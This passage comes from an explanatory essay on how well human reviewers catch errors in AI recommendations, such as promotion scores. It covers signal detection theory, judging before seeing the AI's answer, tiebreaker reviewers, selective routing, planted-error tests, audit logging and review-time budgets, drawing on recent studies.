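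In the standard version of the theory, every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression that something is wrong. The impression is stronger on average when the recommendation really is wrong, but the two kinds overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, her sensitivity is the distance between their averages:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she questions, and her false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that she questions. Her sensitivity is *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct outputs, so their sensitivity was about −0.15 − (−1.28), or 1.13.

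The table shows what a promotion manager with the same sensitivity would do with 200 recommendations, ten of them wrong, at three different thresholds.

| Threshold | Wrong recommendations questioned (of 10) | Right recommendations questioned (of 190) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 4.4 | 19 |
| Low | 7.3 | 57 |

If she moves from the medium threshold to the low one, she catches about three more mistakes but raises 38 more false alarms. To catch more mistakes without raising more false alarms, she has to become more sensitive. With a *d′* of 2, she would catch 7.6 of the ten mistakes and still question only 19 correct recommendations.

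A high threshold for questioning recommendations produces the fewest wrong decisions if the reviewer overrides everything she questions and all mistakes are equally bad. When only 5% of recommendations are wrong, even a rather suspicious one is probably right. If 20% were wrong, the best threshold would be lower and she would catch about a quarter of the errors instead of one in 50. A conscientious reviewer can therefore miss nearly all of an accurate system's errors. Limited attention makes this worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets.

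If questioning a recommendation only means reopening the file, a false alarm wastes a few minutes instead of causing a wrong decision. It then makes sense for managers to question recommendations even when their doubts are slight. Firms should therefore make it easy for them to do so without committing to an override.

According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient also depends on whether that evidence matches an AI's recommendation. Two screen designs could therefore lead to equally accurate decisions but different kinds of mistake, which a firm would miss if it compared only accuracy.

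How well reviewers notice problems depends partly on what they can see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training as reasons people miss signs of a problem. For example, a manager is more likely to notice that the software counted parental leave as absence if the leave record appears next to the score.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness. If a firm has never decided whether a career break should lower someone's score, two careful managers may reasonably disagree about which recommendations are errors, and practice won't resolve their disagreement.

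### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested prompts that force people to deliberate. They showed 199 people pictures of meals online and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

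Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The results of these three forcing prompts did not differ significantly.

| Participants who identified the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
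| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The prompts more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants with prompts must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The prompts therefore seem more likely to have made people generally reluctant to follow the AI than better at spotting its mistakes.

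People also tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Among participants who enjoy demanding mental work, the prompts raised the share who got the whole replacement right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the rise from 3% to about 6% was not significant. But both groups improved at the easier step of identifying the ingredient.

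A more recent trial with medical staff found no benefit from judging before seeing the AI's answer. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they lowered its accuracy during the trial from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

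Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The judge-first group's unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate. The AI was always wrong by then, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Participants' confidence in their own diagnoses fell faster than their trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. A manager deciding on a promotion who has privately rated someone highly may also doubt their own judgement when a supposedly accurate system gives that person a low score.

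The trial was small, and real systems seldom fail so completely. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture, which may have confused people. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own. Deciding first may therefore help in some tasks, but a firm shouldn't assume it will protect against a failing system.

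Having managers record their own judgement before they see the AI's is still useful, because it shows how often they change their minds to match the AI. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that this practice may help people keep their skills, though it takes longer.

### A second reviewer

A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer still has to choose between that answer and her own. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose giving that choice to someone else. One person and the AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Neither person sees the AI's advice, so each can judge the case without having to decide whether to trust the AI.

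Berger and colleagues analysed ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. They compared the answers of people who had received the AI's advice with a combination of people's unaided answers and the AI's. The combined answers were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of these cases, whereas the tiebreaker independently reached the AI's answer in 71%. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the advised person kept the right answer 80% of the time, while the tiebreaker chose it 47% of the time. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than advice. It was still more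 accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

This makes it a poor defence against a system that has started to fail. It also offers no protection when a manager and the AI make the same mistake, such as marking people down for career breaks, because their agreement ends the review.

If people and the AI make their mistakes independently, the accuracy of the final decisions is

*hm* + *h*²(1 − *m*) + (1 − *h*)*mh*

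where *h* is each person's accuracy and *m* is the AI's. The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If managers are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the result is 83%, better than either. But if the AI is 95% accurate, the result is 89%, so the firm would do better to follow the AI. With managers this accurate, the arrangement beats the AI alone only if the AI is less than about 84% accurate.

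The tiebreaker also adds work. Across the datasets, the first person and the AI disagreed in 22% to 49% of cases, which for 200 employees would mean 44 to 98 extra reviews. Some of the benefit may come from consulting more people, since the tiebreaker arrangement was compared with one advised person, not two. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled staff as tiebreakers, because their time then goes to the disputed cases. These results come from recombining old answers, so they don't show how tiebreakers would behave at work, where they might guess that the AI had disagreed with a colleague.

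### Sending only some cases to a person

Selective routing saves effort by sending a person only the cases that seem doubtful. It also changes the reviewer's task, because mistakes are no longer rare among the cases she sees. Suppose the AI is wrong about ten of 200 employees and flags 20 cases as uncertain, six of which are wrong. Nearly a third of the cases the manager sees are mistakes, so she has good reason to lower her threshold for overruling the AI. With the sensitivity of the *EduPanel* experts and the threshold that minimises wrong decisions, she would correct between two and three mistakes and introduce about one. If she reviewed all 200 cases instead, she would correct almost none.

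But she can't correct the four mistakes that the AI did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this problem in reviews for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. It compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with combining flagged cases and ordinary review. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it with the combination. Even if the AI flagged all of those errors, 21 met the target with flagged cases alone and 27 with the combination.

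These numbers depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, but the advantage of checking some unflagged cases doesn't depend on the exact rates. The manager could read 20 randomly chosen files as well as the 20 flagged ones. Without a random sample, the firm can't know how many mistakes the system makes when it is confident.

Routing conflicts with what people want from human involvement. The manager who reads 20 flagged files may improve accuracy more than one who skims all 200, but the other 180 employees get no human judgement. In the earlier experiment where a person stepped in only when the AI had low confidence, people rated the process no fairer than full automation. The 180 decisions may also count as solely automated under European law. Letting those employees appeal to a person would help, though each appeal uses some of the time that routing saved.

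### Planted errors

A firm can measure a reviewer's sensitivity and threshold by mixing in cases with known answers, including some deliberate errors. Reviewers often do poorly on such tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

Reviewers can also notice an error without correcting it. Experts in the *EduPanel* experiment agreed much less with planted errors than with correct outputs, yet revised their own ratings about as often in both cases (21% and 17%). A firm should therefore record what its reviewers decide as well as whether they report a problem.

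Planted errors can also show which kinds of mistake reviewers miss. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to check a student's work that had already been given 5 out of 10. The correct mark was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, and the teachers had a list showing which answers were right. The researchers told some teachers that an AI had given the 5 and others that a colleague had.

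When teachers corrected a mark that was too low, their new mark was further from the right one if they thought an AI had given the original. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label made this gap 22% larger, though the simple averages (1.59 points with the label and 1.39 without) differ by only about 14%. When the original mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. The equivalent in promotions would be a manager who is more likely to accept unfairly low scores from an AI than from a colleague. A test that planted only undeserved high scores would be unlikely to detect this.

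Assessing one person takes many planted errors. If a manager catches four out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. If she catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to between 31% and 50%, but no manager who reviews 200 files a year could also check 100 fake ones. A firm could combine results from many managers to test the process instead of grading individuals on so little evidence.

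An organisation that tests reviewers with planted errors would need to withdraw those cases before they affected anyone. Managers may resent secret tests, and a manager who knows her staff may recognise old files even with the names removed. But adding 20 planted errors to 200 genuine files would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 14%, which gives reviewers a reason to stay alert, though they might also question more correct recommendations.

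### Training and feedback

Training could improve reviewers' sensitivity by teaching them what the AI's mistakes look like, or it could just make them more suspicious, which would change only their threshold. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) concludes that the benefits of training reviewers and of showing them the AI's confidence seem inconsistent.

In experiments with a simulated medical task, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a simple warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. However, the participants weren't experts and might have had more to learn from a warning than an experienced doctor would. A general warning also doesn't identify which recommendations to doubt.

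Feedback on particular cases is more specific, but in promotions it usually comes a year late, and it never comes for the people who were passed over. If the firm plants errors in old cases, it already knows the answers, so a manager could review 30 cases, learn at once which errors she missed, and look at what those files had in common. This seems a sensible use of training time, but Schlicker and colleagues list dedicated training among the conditions that need further research.

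In the Greek experiment, younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology deferred most to the AI's harsh marks. A firm that picks its keenest AI users as reviewers may therefore be choosing the people least likely to correct an unfairly low score.

### Logging approvals as well as overrides

If a firm logs only the decisions where a reviewer overrode the system, the log will contain none of the mistakes that the reviewer failed to notice. It also tends to discourage reviewers from intervening if each entry takes effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues found in *Bias in the Loop* that people accepted more of an AI's mistakes when correcting them took more work. They also found that people's existing attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of whether they detected errors.

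Auditing approvals as well as overrides can reveal the mistakes a reviewer missed. The manager in the earlier example overrides 24 of an accurate system's 200 recommendations, 19 of them wrongly, and misses five mistakes among the 176 she approves. Auditors who read only her overrides will conclude that she intervenes too much. They would have to read about 35 approvals to find one mistake she missed. That is a lot of work, but without it the firm would criticise her only for overriding, and she would learn to approve everything.

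A useful log would record the manager's own view before she saw the AI's, the AI's recommendation, her final decision and how long she had the file open. Auditors should ideally judge each sampled case without knowing what the AI or the manager chose, because they may otherwise defer to the AI themselves. Such records could also help an employer show a court that its reviewers did more than sign off on the AI's recommendations. Standards for checking compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules are still in development, according to Langer, Lazar and Baum.

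### How many minutes per case?

These arrangements take time that reviewers may not have. A manager with four hours for 200 files has 1.2 minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check 48 files, or 24%. The table shows estimates of how long each arrangement would take at five minutes a file. The extra minute included for recording a judgement is a guess.

| Arrangement | Hours for 200 employees |
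|---|---|
| Read every file once | 16.7 |
| Read every file and record a judgement before seeing the AI's | 20.0 |
| Read every file, with a second reviewer for 22–49% of cases | 20.3–24.8 |
| Read every file, plus 20 planted cases | 18.3 |
| Read 20 flagged files | 1.7 |
| Read 20 flagged files and 20 chosen at random | 3.3 |

The manager has time for only the last two in her afternoon. If a firm asks her to do any of the others without giving her more time, she will do it faster and less carefully.

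*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

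By April 2026, each active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load had doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

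On these figures, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, but the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so a reviewer who spent the same time on each change gave less attention to each line.

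Code quality at the company did not suddenly fall. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they didn't seem to make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people missed, or the earlier human reviews had not caught much. He and colleagues caution that their measures don't capture many defects, incidents and longer-term maintenance problems. The study also covered only one company, which had generous AI budgets, and code changes are easier to reverse than decisions such as promotions.

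Greater AI accuracy doesn't necessarily offset a higher volume of work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency where AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate. The agency still approves 1.5 times as many harmful applications as before. He et al. recommend that organisations set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, alongside output targets, and decide in advance what can go through without human review.

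A firm that has time for only 48 careful reviews must also decide whose files to review. Choosing the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest will probably correct the most mistakes. A random sample would correct fewer, but would show how often the system is wrong in cases nobody suspects. Reviewing the files of employees who ask would give a human judgement to those who want one most, but would miss anyone who doesn't know that the software misread her record. For decisions as rare and important as promotions, though, the firm may not need to ration reviews so tightly, since reading all 200 files would take about 100 minutes for each of the ten senior posts.
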